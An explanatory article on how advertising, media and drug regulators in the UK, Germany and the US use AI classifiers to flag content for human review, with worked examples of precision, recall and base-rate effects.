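# Regulators that use their own AI classifiers to police content at scale

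## What does it mean for a regulator to police content with its own AI?

Some regulators of advertising, media, medicines and elections now use AI models to scan large volumes of published material, and their staff then judge what the models flag. In early 2025 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, captured an online ad that promoted an alcoholic drink as "Gentle on the Waistline". A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, flagged the ad as a possible breach because the phrase implied help with weight control. ASA specialists in alcohol advertising reviewed the ad and agreed. The quoted wording comes from an anonymised mock-up in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), so the original may have differed slightly.

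### Flags and errors

The model in that example is a classifier, which sorts items into categories, here "possible breach" and "no breach". It flags ads that may break a rule, and the regulator's staff decide whether they do.

Engineers can build a classifier by training it on past cases that people have labelled, so that it picks up whatever features went with each label. They can also give a general language model written instructions. For the alcohol ads, the ASA gave its model the alcohol section of the UK advertising code, examples from past rulings and the principles its experts apply, and told it to flag likely breaches with a reason for each.

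Many classifiers give each item a score, and the regulator chooses a threshold above which items are flagged. A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but its instructions have a similar effect. Telling it to "flag anything doubtful" will catch more items than telling it to "flag clear breaches".

Suppose a regulator scans 100 ads and somehow knows the truth about every one of them. The numbers here are invented.

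| | Breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all scanned ads that are breaches, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged ads that are breaches, here 6 of 15, or 40%, which is roughly what the ASA estimated for its alcohol trial. Recall is the share of all breaches that the classifier flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of compliant ads that it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which in the same table is 9 of 15, or 60%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 10% false positive rate even though most of the flags that staff read are wrong.

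If the regulator lowers the threshold, the classifier might flag 30 ads, 8 of them breaches. Recall rises to 80%, precision drops to about 27%, and staff have twice as many flags to read.

Precision also depends on something the engineers do not control. Keep recall at 60% and the false positive rate at 10%, but let only 1 ad in 100 be a breach. Out of 1,000 ads the classifier now flags 6 of the 10 breaches and 99 of the 990 compliant ads, and precision falls below 6% though nobody has touched the model. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

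precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Real base rates can be nearly that low. The ASA judged about 2% of the alcohol ads in its sample very likely non-compliant.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure because it depends on breaches the classifier missed, which people may never have looked at. The ASA had to estimate it by testing a sample of the ads its model had let through.

### Whose model, whose content

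A regulator that uses a classifier applies a statute or public code to material on somebody else's servers, and it usually has to write to the advertiser or ask the platform to act. Platforms also screen ads with classifiers, but they apply their own terms on their own services and can refuse an ad outright. Meta, for example, told advertisers that it would begin running every ad through a classifier in 2026, according to FinTech Global's *Regulators unleash AI as ad complaints become obsolete* (2026).

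Regulators also examine AI systems that firms sell or operate, such as a bank's trading algorithm or the software in a self-driving car. They may do this without using any AI themselves.

A regulator polices content with its own AI only when it, or a contractor working for it, runs the model on content from the firms the regulator oversees. Either a copywriter or a machine may have produced the content.

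Press coverage tends to treat these arrangements as the same. FinTech Global supports its claim of worldwide interest in AI-driven detection with two examples: the AI enforcement unit that the US Federal Trade Commission set up in January 2026, and a $930,000 fine on Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. Those firms had presented ordinary email-list buying as an AI service. The offence was a false claim about AI, so the case does not show whether the commission uses AI to detect offences.

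Policing content can overlap with policing AI systems. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced wider oversight of drug promotion. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* reports that this includes "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions". An agency that ran a classifier over the answers of a drug company's chatbot would be checking both the company's content and its AI system.

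### Automated content

Some of the content these regulators scan is automated, meaning that software writes, varies or places the ads, posts or pages. An advertiser can give a platform a few headlines and pictures, and the platform's software will combine them into many versions, each aimed at the people most likely to respond. The FDA's list also mentions "dark ads", which only the targeted users see.

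Enforcement that relies on complaints is poor at catching ads that appear briefly to a few hundred receptive people. Someone has to see the ad, suspect that it breaks a rule and take the trouble to write in, and such an ad may never reach anyone who would. In the alcohol trial, the ASA found ads of concern that the public had not complained about.

The ASA considers the volume of ads too large for people alone to review. An early description of its monitoring, ASA's *Our Active Ad Monitoring system*, put the volume at more than 100,000 ads a month. The ASA counted 28 million in 2024, ten times the previous year, and ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* puts the 2025 total at more than 60 million. Spending one minute on each of those 60 million ads would take a million hours, or more than 500 people working full-time for a year. The totals have grown partly because the ASA extended the system's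 reach. They include every ad the system captured, whoever or whatever made it, so they don't measure how much advertising is automated.

### From keyword crawlers to language models

Regulators began to automate this kind of search long before language models existed. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invited bids for a system to look for investment fraud on the web. It would search for phrases such as "get rich quick" and copy the pages into a database for investigators, according to Accountancy Age's *PricewaterhouseCoopers leads uproar over internet spying plans*. Privacy advocates protested, and several companies, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, refused to bid. In *Chairman Arthur Levitt Issues Statement on Internet Search System* (2000), the SEC's chairman replied that the system would read only public pages, and compared it to a tool for finding a newspaper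 article faster.

A keyword search is the crudest kind of classifier. A search for "get rich quick" would flag a consumer charity's page warning against such schemes and miss a fraudster's page that says "build wealth fast".

Tax agencies took the idea further. The Dutch tax administration had a web-scraping tool, XENON, by 2004. Such tools collect data from web pages and match it against data the agency already holds, which does not strictly require AI, according to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*. In Sweden, staff steered a "spider" by writing a profile of the sites they wanted it to find, and The Local's *Web spider to hunt tax dodgers* (2007) reported that better profiles gave better results. *Error 404*, an article on tax enforcement written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, counts at least 70 AI systems at tax administrations in 18 member states.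 Tax agencies mostly used web pages as clues to something else, such as the owner's undeclared income, whereas an advertising regulator checks whether the page or ad is itself an offence.

By the late 2010s the SEC had moved from keywords to text analysis. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that processes the disclosure forms investment advisers file each year. Software first converts each form into plain text. A statistical method then groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without anyone naming the topics beforehand. A model trained on advisers whom staff had previously referred for enforcement then sorts current filers into high, medium and low priority. Staff receive the high-priority cases with a rough indication of which features counted most. The training data is a weakness because it reflects what earlier investigators chose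 to pursue, so the model may keep finding the same violations and missing others.

*Government by Algorithm* is the starting point for much of the later American work on the subject. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned it, and an ACUS official later called it "seminal" in The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*. The researchers searched public sources between January and August 2019 for signs of AI at 142 large civilian agencies. They found 157 uses at 64 of the agencies (45%), counting plans and pilots along with working systems. They rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated. They left out the regulation of firms' own AI to focus on the government's use of the technology.

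*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a follow-up for the same body, compares the earlier report's 157 uses with the more than 1,200 current and planned uses that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found two years later. Some of the increase probably comes from how the uses were counted, since the earlier team relied on what agencies had made public. ACUS adopted recommendations on such tools in December 2024. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) lists enforcement tasks that include monitoring compliance, choosing whom to investigate and gathering evidence.

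Regulators began using large language models for this work in about 2023. UKTN's *UK advertising regulator trials AI ad monitoring* (2025) dates the ASA's first experiments with AI to 2023, although the ASA dates its investment in data science to 2021. Peters & Peters' *AI advertising and green claims* (2026) reports that the ASA's monitoring system was running by 2023. According to the ASA, that system used machine learning and "increasingly" large language models in 2024.

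Newer models need less preparation to enforce a new rule. A purpose-trained classifier needs labelled examples of each problem it has to find, such as a missing risk warning in a cryptocurrency ad, whereas a newer model can be prompted with the text of the rules and some past rulings. This let the ASA use AI to check nearly 6,000 ads against the entire alcohol section of its rules, including for problems its staff had not thought to look for. It had never attempted this with AI before.

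### What can follow a flag

The mildest outcome is a published statistic. After the alcohol trial, the ASA estimated that 96% of alcohol ads were very likely compliant, 2% very likely non-compliant and 2% borderline. It named no advertisers, though it planned to contact those with problem ads separately. Such a figure can even help an industry, since the ASA wants it to inform debate about whether the rules are proportionate.

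When a classifier flags an ad, a person then reads it, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". KIVI, the tool that Germany's media authorities share, monitors more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day and prepares possible violations for trained staff, according to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*. Many flags lead to nothing beyond such a review, and the firm may never learn that a machine picked out its ad.

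In September 2025 the FDA announced thousands of letters telling drug companies to remove misleading ads, along with about 100 cease-and-desist letters. It had sent one warning letter to a drug company in 2023 and none in 2024. A week after the announcement, Levy and Wicks (2025), in *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*, counted 35 warning letters and 40 milder "untitled" letters online. The FDA also mentioned in the announcement that it uses AI tools to search for and review drug ads, but it did not say that AI had chosen the recipients, and AgencyIQ noted that it gave no further detail about the tools.

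Some regulators go on to publish a ruling that names the firm. The ASA censured Travelodge, Accor, Hilton and Booking.com for overstating how many cheap rooms they offered. Pinsent Masons' *Hotel firms warned over misleading ads after AI-driven investigation* credits the case to AI monitoring.

The regulator can also have the advertiser or, failing that, the platform change or remove the ad. Advertisers amended or withdrew 33,903 ads in 2024 after ASA action, and the ASA had identified 94% of them with its monitoring system, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*. That percentage covers only how the ASA found the ads, so it doesn't show that software decided what happened to them. Gambling firms that ignore the rules risk being referred to the platform or to the Gambling Commission, their statutory regulator, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator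 launches AI-assisted review of gambling advertising*.

The ASA cannot impose fines, but other regulators can. In April 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined the AA, the motoring company, £4.2 million because its driving schools had left a booking fee out of their advertised prices. Foot Anstey's *From a slap on the wrist to multi‑million pound penalty* treats the decision as a warning that such pricing is no longer a matter for the ASA alone. The fine indicates how much a misleading ad can now cost a British firm, however the regulator finds it.

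At the ASA and the German authorities, staff judge the flagged items. A flag can also take effect automatically, as in a Dutch example that *Error 404* gives from outside content regulation. The tax administration used a model to look for fraud in childcare allowances, and a flag could stop a family's payments and trigger a demand for everything already paid, with no human input. The demands averaged €35,000, and later inquiries found the model's predictions wrong in 94% of cases.

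## Which regulators do this, and how do their systems work?

The ASA and Germany's media authorities have published enough to show how their systems handle an ad or a post, from capture to decision. The FDA has explained little about how it uses AI to monitor drug ads. Among election regulators, the UK's Electoral Commission has run a pilot.

### Active Ad Monitoring in the UK

The ASA is a self-regulator. The advertising industry funds it, and an industry body, the Committee of Advertising Practice, writes the code it enforces. Its approach may therefore not suit a state agency that can impose fines. The ASA is still the best place to start because it publishes more about its AI than state regulators do.

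The ASA used to rely on complaints and slow manual searches. Its data science team, which had six people by 2024 according to Marketing Beat, wrote the monitoring software in-house. The software processes ads in stages.

In the first stage, capture, software collects paid ads from social media, search engines and other websites, along with influencers' posts. The ASA draws on public sources, its own monitoring tools and unnamed proprietary datasets. Later stages cannot catch an ad that appears in none of these sources. The ASA's *AI at work in advertising ad regulation* describes an early project on cryptocurrency in which the software collected ads by relevant advertisers from several social media platforms. This step would probably have missed promoters the ASA had never heard of, so no classifier would have checked their ads.

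Most of what the software captures is irrelevant to the ASA's investigations, so a filter picks out the ads on topics that people have chosen, such as green claims by airlines. According to the ASA, the system supported more than 30 projects in 2025, on subjects including gambling, environmental claims, prescription-only weight-loss medicines and cosmetic surgery clinics outside the UK.

This makes the headline figure easy to misread. The 60 million ads that the system processed in 2025 may well include a mattress ad with a false discount, but the software probably won't flag it unless the ASA has set up a project on false discounts.

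A model then flags possible breaches among the ads on the topic and gives a reason for each. The ASA's briefing uses "AI-based filtering" for both this step and the topic filter, and one model could do both for a narrow question. In the cryptocurrency project, the rules required a risk warning and barred ads from encouraging people to invest with credit, so the software had specific faults to look for.

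Weight-loss injections show why the ASA wants more than a keyword search. ASA rulings in 2025 established that all injectable weight-loss treatments are prescription-only medicines, which firms must not advertise to the public. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *ASA And CAP Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that a firm can break this rule without naming a product, by using the phrase "weight-loss injections" or a picture of an injection device. A search for brand names would miss both. The large language models in the ASA's alcohol trial could analyse text and images together, as enforcing such a rule requires.

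Each week, specialists receive an organised list of flagged ads with explanations. They can also browse and search the material through a web interface, including ads the models didn't flag. If they judge that an ad breaks the rules, they contact the advertiser or work with the platform to remove it.

Most cases end without publicity when the advertiser amends or withdraws the ad. The system identified 94% of such ads in 2024, but Marketing Beat reports that it led to only 41 published rulings that year, almost 15% of the ASA's total.

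Marketing Beat adds that 84% of the corrected ads were unpaid, and that most cases concerned claims on companies' own websites or social media accounts. If both percentages refer to the same total, at least 78% of the corrected ads were unpaid and found by the system. The ASA's summaries give more prominence to paid ads and influencers, so they may give readers too narrow an idea of what the system covers.

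The ASA also uses the system to check whether its rulings have had any effect. In 2023 it ruled against airlines that had made misleading claims to be "sustainable" or "eco-friendly". When it later monitored about 140,000 ads, it found five that clearly broke the rules. This suggests that airlines changed their advertising, but the count leaves out borderline cases and any breaches the models missed.

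#### Growth

The early version covered only some of the issues the ASA was working on. The ASA scanned 28 million ads in 2024. It aimed to reach 50 million a year by the end of 2025 and scanned more than 60 million.

In 2012 the ASA devoted 5% of its regulatory resources to proactive work, meaning work that does not wait for a complaint. By the end of 2025 the share was 45%, and Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance reports that it had overtaken work on complaints. These percentages measure effort rather than results. The ASA still resolved more than 40,000 complaints in 2025, concerning 25,397 ads.

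According to the ASA's *Annual Report 2025*, 22,383 ads were amended or removed that year, a third fewer than in 2024, although the system processed more than twice as many ads. Compliance may have improved, or the 2024 projects may have happened to find more ads that were easy to correct. Either way, the number of ads a regulator scans is a poor guide to how much enforcement it does.

### KIVI in Germany

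German states supervise the media through 14 media authorities. These are public bodies, but the law requires them to keep their distance from the state. All 14 use KIVI, whose name combines the German abbreviation for AI with the Latin *vigilare*, "to be vigilant".

The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a feasibility study in 2019. Condat AG, a Berlin software company, began developing the tool in 2020 and had a prototype running within half a year. The authority then extended the tool one platform at a time, from Twitter and YouTube to Telegram and the Russian network VK. The authority for Berlin and Brandenburg has used it since 2022.

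KIVI searches for hate speech, depictions of violence, pornography and other material harmful to minors. Some of this content is criminal, such as incitement to hatred or the symbols of banned organisations, and the person who posted it may be a private individual rather than a firm. That person could be prosecuted if staff confirm the suspicion and pass the case on, whereas an advertiser that the ASA rules against risks bad publicity and the withdrawal of its ad.

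Two state governments have described the tool in answers to members of the far-right party AfD, one of whom raised concerns about surveillance and prior censorship. Berlin's government answered in January in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026), using a statement from the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg. Thuringia's government answered in August in Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026).

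#### From keyword to case file

The authorities maintain secret lists of keywords, and KIVI starts by searching public websites and social media for them. It can also follow links from suspicious pages. The Berlin authority adds sites that people have reported to it. KIVI does not search closed groups, such as private Telegram chats.

This first step resembles the keyword search that the SEC planned in 2000 and has the same weakness. A post that avoids every word on the lists may never reach the more sophisticated steps, unless a suspicious page links to it or somebody reports it.

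KIVI then scrapes the pages and analyses the text, pictures and video. For pictures it uses Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. The analysis runs on Amazon's servers in Dublin. Part of the authorities' classifier is therefore a general American product that they did not train. Condat has recently improved how KIVI recognises Arabic and English content.

The choice of supplier also raises a data-protection question. Thuringia's government confirmed that personal data can leave the European Union. For transfers to the United States, it relies on a European Commission decision that American companies in a certified privacy scheme protect data adequately. It also confirmed that outside services process sensitive data, such as political opinions, and said the state's media authority had assessed this under data-protection law.

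KIVI shows staff what type of violation a flagged item probably contains before they open it. Staff can have certain kinds of content blurred at first, which reduces some of the strain of viewing violent images all day. If a reviewer confirms the suspicion, the case goes to the legal team before the authority takes further steps. The Berlin authority's staff decide whether to open a case under media law and leave the final judgement on criminal law to others.

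After review, staff return unconfirmed flags to KIVI as training data so that it can learn from the errors, according to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia. The authorities may also train it on text and pictures from closed cases, after removing the link to the account that posted them. Because both kinds of example come from content that a person or a tool had already noticed, they can help KIVI avoid repeating false alarms but contain little information about the violations it missed.

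#### Scale, cost and loose ends

KIVI's daily total of just over 10,000 profiles and websites isn't directly comparable to the roughly 164,000 ads a day that Active Ad Monitoring averaged in 2025. One profile can hold hundreds of posts, and KIVI may check the same profile every day.

KIVI is cheap to run. The Berlin authority put the running costs at about €900 a month. All 14 authorities share the costs, and it is unclear from its reply whether €900 is the total or Berlin's share, but even 14 times that amount would be only about €12,600 a month. Staff time probably costs far more, but the Berlin authority doesn't record how much of it goes into checking flags. Several of its employees use KIVI, none of them full-time.

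The authority also keeps few statistics. When the AfD member asked how many finds its staff had confirmed, the authority replied that it had no breakdown by type of offence, and it gave no total. It also had no breakdown of cases passed to the police or of the sites that produced the most flags. Without such figures, outsiders can't work out how often KIVI's flags in Berlin are right.

The two governments also described access differently. Berlin's government said that no public bodies other than the media authorities can use the system, while Thuringia's listed law enforcement among those that may have access to its media authority's data. Both accounts can be true if prosecutors receive case files but cannot log in.

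When the AfD members asked whether KIVI obeys robots.txt, a file in which website operators list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, Thuringia's government did not answer the question. It replied that KIVI searches public content and that the authority is carrying out its legal duties. It is debatable whether a regulator's scraper should respect such a file, since any publisher could use one to keep the regulator out.

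### The FDA and drug advertising

Most of the letters that the FDA announced on September 9, 2025 were general warnings, and an agency doesn't need a classifier to send the same warning to a whole industry. But the roughly 100 cease-and-desist letters, a mix of warning letters and untitled letters, objected to particular ads, web pages and interviews.

The FDA announced its AI surveillance of drug ads on the same day, but it has not said that an AI flag prompted any particular letter.

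The letters give few clues about whether the agency used AI. Levy and Wicks noticed that the first 40 untitled letters concerned only 29 drugs, and that officials appeared to have signed and released all of them within 15 minutes, shortly after 5 pm. Most were short and lacked the usual citations of specific legal provisions. The agency had also sent several letters about one product, where it would once have combined its objections in a single letter. An agency might produce a batch like this by using AI to find ads or draft letters, or by preparing the letters by hand with the aim of reaching an impressive total.

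#### What the targets suggest

The FDA sent more than 200 letters about the promotion of prescription drugs in 2025, the most in nearly 25 years, according to King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Manufacturers received 74 of them, all but five on or after September 9. In 42 of the 74, the FDA objected to television ads.

Regulators don't need AI to find out what airs on national television. Manufacturers must also send the FDA their promotional material, with Form 2253, when they first publish it. AI could help staff review those submissions, but this would be a different task from searching the web for ads nobody has submitted.

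The case for automated searching is stronger for sellers of compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix and the FDA does not approve. On September 9 the agency sent 58 warning letters about advertising for compounded weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs. Many of the sellers' websites claimed that a product was "the same as" or "similar to" an approved brand. Software is good at finding repeated phrases on many small sites, but an employee with a search engine could also have found these, given enough time.

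Some manufacturers had not filed the material at issue. In March 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to ImmunityBio, the maker of a bladder-cancer drug called Anktiva, over a television ad and a podcast. In the podcast, the company's executive chairman said the drug "actually can treat all cancers". ImmunityBio had not submitted the podcast when it first came out, so the agency presumably learned of it another way. Software, a competitor or an ordinary listener could have found it.

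#### What officials have said

In March 2026, Jason Cober, who had spent eight years as a project manager in the FDA's drug-promotion office, told a conference of regulatory specialists that outsiders did not know how the agency was using Elsa, its internal AI assistant. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* that he urged companies to ask the agency directly.

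Two months later, at the annual meeting of the Food and Drug Law Institute, FDA officials acknowledged using AI "in connection with" untitled and warning letters about promotional material, according to Turow (2026) in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. Turow writes that officials had previously denied in public that the agency used AI for enforcement or external communications.

That phrase could equally mean that AI finds the ads, or that it summarises the evidence or drafts paragraphs after a person has found them. Turow, a lawyer writing for companies that the FDA regulates, does not say which. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers a panel at the same meeting and mentions neither kind of letter, so Turow's account has no independent support. The earlier denials are hard to reconcile with the September 2025 announcement, unless the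 agency does not count surveillance as enforcement.

One of the speakers, Steven Musser of the FDA's food programme, said that current tools may count how many papers support a conclusion without weighing the quality of the research, and that their answers can change from one query to the next. Both limits would matter for reviewing drug ads, since many of the agency's objections concern how well a trial supports a claim.

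An FDA letter to Alnylam, which makes the heart drug Amvuttra, illustrates the judgement involved. The company said on its website that patients had a 36% lower risk of death over three and a half years. The FDA objected that the last six months came after the controlled part of the trial, when patients on placebo had switched to the drug, leaving no untreated group for comparison. To flag such a claim for the right reason, a model would have to connect a percentage on a web page with the design of the trial behind it. Turow mentions an internal framework for checking models' outputs against the FDA's own data but reports no results from it.

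#### Enforcement in 2026

The letters slowed after the burst in September. Covington counted nine untitled letters and one warning letter from the FDA's drug-promotion office in the first quarter of 2026. The office posted ten untitled letters and no warning letters in the second quarter, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). That is about three letters a month, well below the pace of late 2025 but well above that of early 2025, when manufacturers received five letters in more than eight months.

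In *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, Levy and Koblitz (2026) guessed that the agency was sending "filler" in July to meet an internal quota. The slow, steady rate of letters does suggest that it depends on something other than detection, such as staffing or a decision about how many to send. Even if AI were finding many more violations, the public might not see more letters.

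Several of the letters went to companies the FDA was already watching. It had sent similar letters on September 9 about two of the drugs it wrote about in January, Anktiva and the allergy spray Neffy. BeOne, which makes the leukaemia drug Brukinsa, received one letter about a television ad in January and another in May. Staff who had read the first file would have known where to look. The ads were also similar. In each, a patient ended up on a mountaintop while a voice promised a clear view of the future.

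The untitled letters covered a wider range of media in the second quarter. At least seven of the nine first-quarter letters concerned television ads, while most second-quarter letters concerned other material, including web pages, promotional emails and a patient brochure. One objected to Pfizer's Facebook video ads for a lymphoma drug. Targeted ads like these are natural candidates for automated surveillance. *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the company had 15 days to respond, but does not indicate how the agency found the ads.

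More recently, the FDA sent a letter to the drugmaker Arcutis about a *Good Morning America* segment in which the gymnast Simone Biles praised the company's skin drug without mentioning its risks, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*. Millions of people could have seen the segment and reported it, so the FDA could have learned of it without a classifier.

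The FDA continued to send letters in larger numbers to sellers of compounded drugs. Covington counted more than 30 warning letters to compounders of weight-loss drugs in the first quarter of 2026. If any FDA cases are coming from AI surveillance, these are the most likely ones, but the agency has not confirmed that.

### What the software decides alone

Neither the ASA nor the German authorities let software impose sanctions. Thuringia's government was the most explicit, saying that KIVI makes no legal assessments and triggers no automated administrative decisions, and that staff check every case it identifies.

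The FDA has given no comparable account of its procedure. Turow, a lawyer, advises companies to check as a precaution whether the agency's letters contain AI-generated analysis that no human reviewed, but cites no letter that did. The Dutch childcare model, which could stop a family's payments by itself, therefore has no known counterpart among these three.

When KIVI does not flag a page, usually nobody reads it, so the software's decision is final unless someone complains. The Berlin authority told the state parliament that KIVI does not decide which content is reportable and which is harmless, but that is true only of the items it flags, because a person reads them.

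The same is true of advertising on a larger scale. If ASA specialists had looked at one in every thousand of the ads captured in 2025, a proportion invented for illustration, they would have read 60,000 ads, and software alone would have screened out more than 59 million. No advertiser has a reason to appeal against such a decision. A competitor who follows the rules or a customer misled by the ad might have one, but neither would know that a decision had been made.

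People also shape the results before the software runs, through the topics they choose at the ASA and the keywords they enter in Germany.

| Regulator | What the system scans | Volume | What the software decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASA (UK, self-regulator) | Paid online ads, influencers' posts and other online advertising | More than 60 million ads in 2025 | Which ads are on topic and which to flag, with a reason | Which topics to pursue, whether an ad breaks the rules, and what to do about it |
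| 14 media authorities (Germany), with KIVI | Public websites and social media profiles | More than 10,000 a day | Which items to flag and what type of violation each probably contains | Which keywords to use, whether there is a violation, and whether to open a case |
| FDA (US) | Drug ads; sources not published | Not published | Not published; officials reportedly acknowledged using AI in connection with letters | Not published in detail |

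## How often are the flags wrong?

The ASA has published estimates of how often its model flags ads that comply and how often it misses breaches. In its alcohol trial, staff rejected about 60% of the flags, and the model missed roughly a third of the possible breaches. Germany's media authorities have disclosed what share of KIVI's flags their staff confirm, but not how much the tool misses. The Electoral Commission has given three numbers from its pilot. The FDA has released no error rates.

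### The alcohol trial

The ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid ads for alcoholic drinks, alcohol-free alternatives, and venues or events involving alcohol. People in the UK saw these ads over one month in early 2025 on social media, in search results and in display space on websites. A large language model, prompted with the rules, past rulings and expert principles, assessed the text and images of thousands of ads within minutes.

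Specialists in alcohol advertising then reviewed every ad the model had flagged and found that about 40% were possible breaches (the model's precision). The ASA also checked a sample of the ads the model had passed, and estimated that the model had flagged about 65% of all possible breaches (its recall).

The ASA's precision figure counts any "possible breach", which appears to include borderline ads as well as very likely breaches. The ASA judged 2% of the ads for alcoholic drinks very likely non-compliant and another 2% borderline. If the model caught both groups equally often, only about 20% of its flags were for ads that the ASA thought very likely to break the rules. The true share is probably higher, because the model did best on clear breaches.

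According to the ASA, the model's results were very strong on the "more definitive" rules and weaker on rules that call for subjective judgement. It is fairly clear whether an ad for alcohol-free beer states the drink's strength, but much less clear whether a cartoon animal appeals particularly to children. One of the ASA's mock-ups combined such an animal with flying underwear and the line "The night of your life". The model flagged it for linking alcohol to sexual success, among other things, and the specialists thought it would need further investigation. Two experienced regulators might disagree about an ad like that, so some of the model's apparent errors may be reasonable judgements.

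The ASA did not publish separate figures for each rule. The 40% is an average across rules, so the model may be right nearly every time on some and wrong often enough on others to waste the specialists' time.

The ASA assessed ads for alcohol-free products separately and found that about 48% may have broken a rule. This figure is not an error rate. Almost all of the potential problems were ads that left out the drink's alcoholic strength or stated it unclearly. The rule on stating strength exists for people who want to avoid even the 0.5% alcohol that an "alcohol-free" beer can contain.

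All these figures come from a model available in 2025. Language models have improved a good deal since then, and the ASA said it was experimenting with newer ones to reduce false positives, so a repeat of the trial would probably give better results.

### What the percentages mean in ads

The ASA didn't publish full counts, but its percentages allow a rough reconstruction. The table is only an illustration, and assumes 6,000 ads, all for alcoholic drinks, of which 4% were possible breaches.

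| | Possible breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 156 | 234 | 390 |
| Not flagged | 84 | 5,526 | 5,610 |
| Total | 240 | 5,760 | 6,000 |

With a recall of 65%, the model flags 156 of the 240 possible breaches. If those 156 make up 40% of all flags, there are 390 flags, and 234 of them are on compliant ads. The false positive rate is 234 out of 5,760 compliant ads, or about 4.1%.

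The real numbers will have differed somewhat. The ASA estimates that 96% of the ads complied, give or take one percentage point, so there could have been 180 to 300 possible breaches. Some of the 6,000 ads were for alcohol-free products, which probably added to the flags. One count the ASA did publish, of 101 ads it assessed as likely non-compliant, fits the table fairly well, since 2% of 6,000 is 120.

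A specialist reading these ads at random would find about one possible breach in every 25, compared with one in every two or three among the flagged ads. This is why the ASA could describe 40% precision as a worthwhile use of its experts' time, even though most flags were wrong.

An advertiser that follows the rules will care more about the false positive rate. At 4.1% per ad, a firm with 20 compliant ads would have a 56% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because ads from one campaign share slogans and pictures, so the model will tend to flag many of them or none. The ASA plans to link ads from the same campaign, partly to avoid reviewing the same material twice.

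### When breaches are rarer

If the ASA ran the same model on a sector where only 0.4% of ads were possible breaches, a scan of 60,000 ads would include 240 of them. The model would still catch 156, but it would also flag about 2,430 compliant ads, and precision would fall to about 6%. That is about as low as the Dutch childcare model's precision, but an ASA flag only sends an ad to a specialist.

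For the alcohol-free ads, with a base rate of 48%, about 94% of the flags would be right if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. In practice both rates would probably change, since a model should find a missing statement easier to spot than an irresponsible tone. Even so, a vendor could truthfully report a precision of 94%, 40% or 6% for the same model, depending on which ads it chose for the test.

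For the same reason, the topic filter affects accuracy as well as cost. The ASA ran the trial on ads it had already selected for their connection with alcohol. If it had applied the alcohol prompt to every ad it captured, the base rate would have been far lower, and wrong flags would have far outnumbered right ones unless the model made almost no mistakes on unrelated ads.

Flags also become less reliable as firms start to comply. In the ASA's follow-up on airlines, only five of about 140,000 ads clearly broke the rules, so a classifier with a false positive rate of 4.1% would have produced around 5,700 wrong flags. The ASA must have used something more selective or had staff check a large number of wrong flags. A regulator that measured its model's precision before a crackdown would need to measure it again afterwards.

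### Choosing a threshold

Under the British code, nobody who is, or seems to be, under 25 may drink, gamble or play a significant role in an alcohol or gambling ad, with a few exceptions. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) describes how the regulator checked ads against this rule. Its software captured about 13,000 different ads and social media posts from the second half of 2025. An age-prediction model found human faces in 4,841 of them and flagged any ad with someone who might be under 30. Experts then judged whether that person was, or seemed to be, under 25.

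The five-year margin allows for errors in the model's estimates. Suppose these vary around a person's real age with a standard deviation of three years, a figure invented for illustration. The model would then miss a 24-year-old 37% of the time with a threshold of 25 and about 2% of the time with a threshold of 30. But the higher threshold would also make it flag a 28-year-old, whom the rules allow, 75% of the time instead of 16%.

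The ASA accepted a threshold that produces many wrong flags in order to miss fewer young people. This makes sense when the only immediate consequence of a wrong flag is that an expert has to look at a photograph. The same threshold would be hard to defend if the software removed ads automatically.

Of the ads with faces, the experts rated 90.6% green, meaning a breach was unlikely, 7.8% amber (roughly 380 ads) and 1.7% red (roughly 80). The model's precision is unknown because the ASA didn't publish how many ads the model flagged, and the green group includes both ads that the model passed and ads that it flagged but the experts cleared. If the model flagged 1,000 ads, about 46% of the flags led to an amber or red rating, and if it flagged 2,000, about 23% did.

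The ASA also did not publish an estimate of recall. The model could miss a breach by failing to find a face or by overestimating the person's age. If it caught 95% of the relevant cases at each step, it would catch only about 90% overall. An age estimate from a face alone also leaves out clues that the experts used, such as clothing, the setting or a tagged university.

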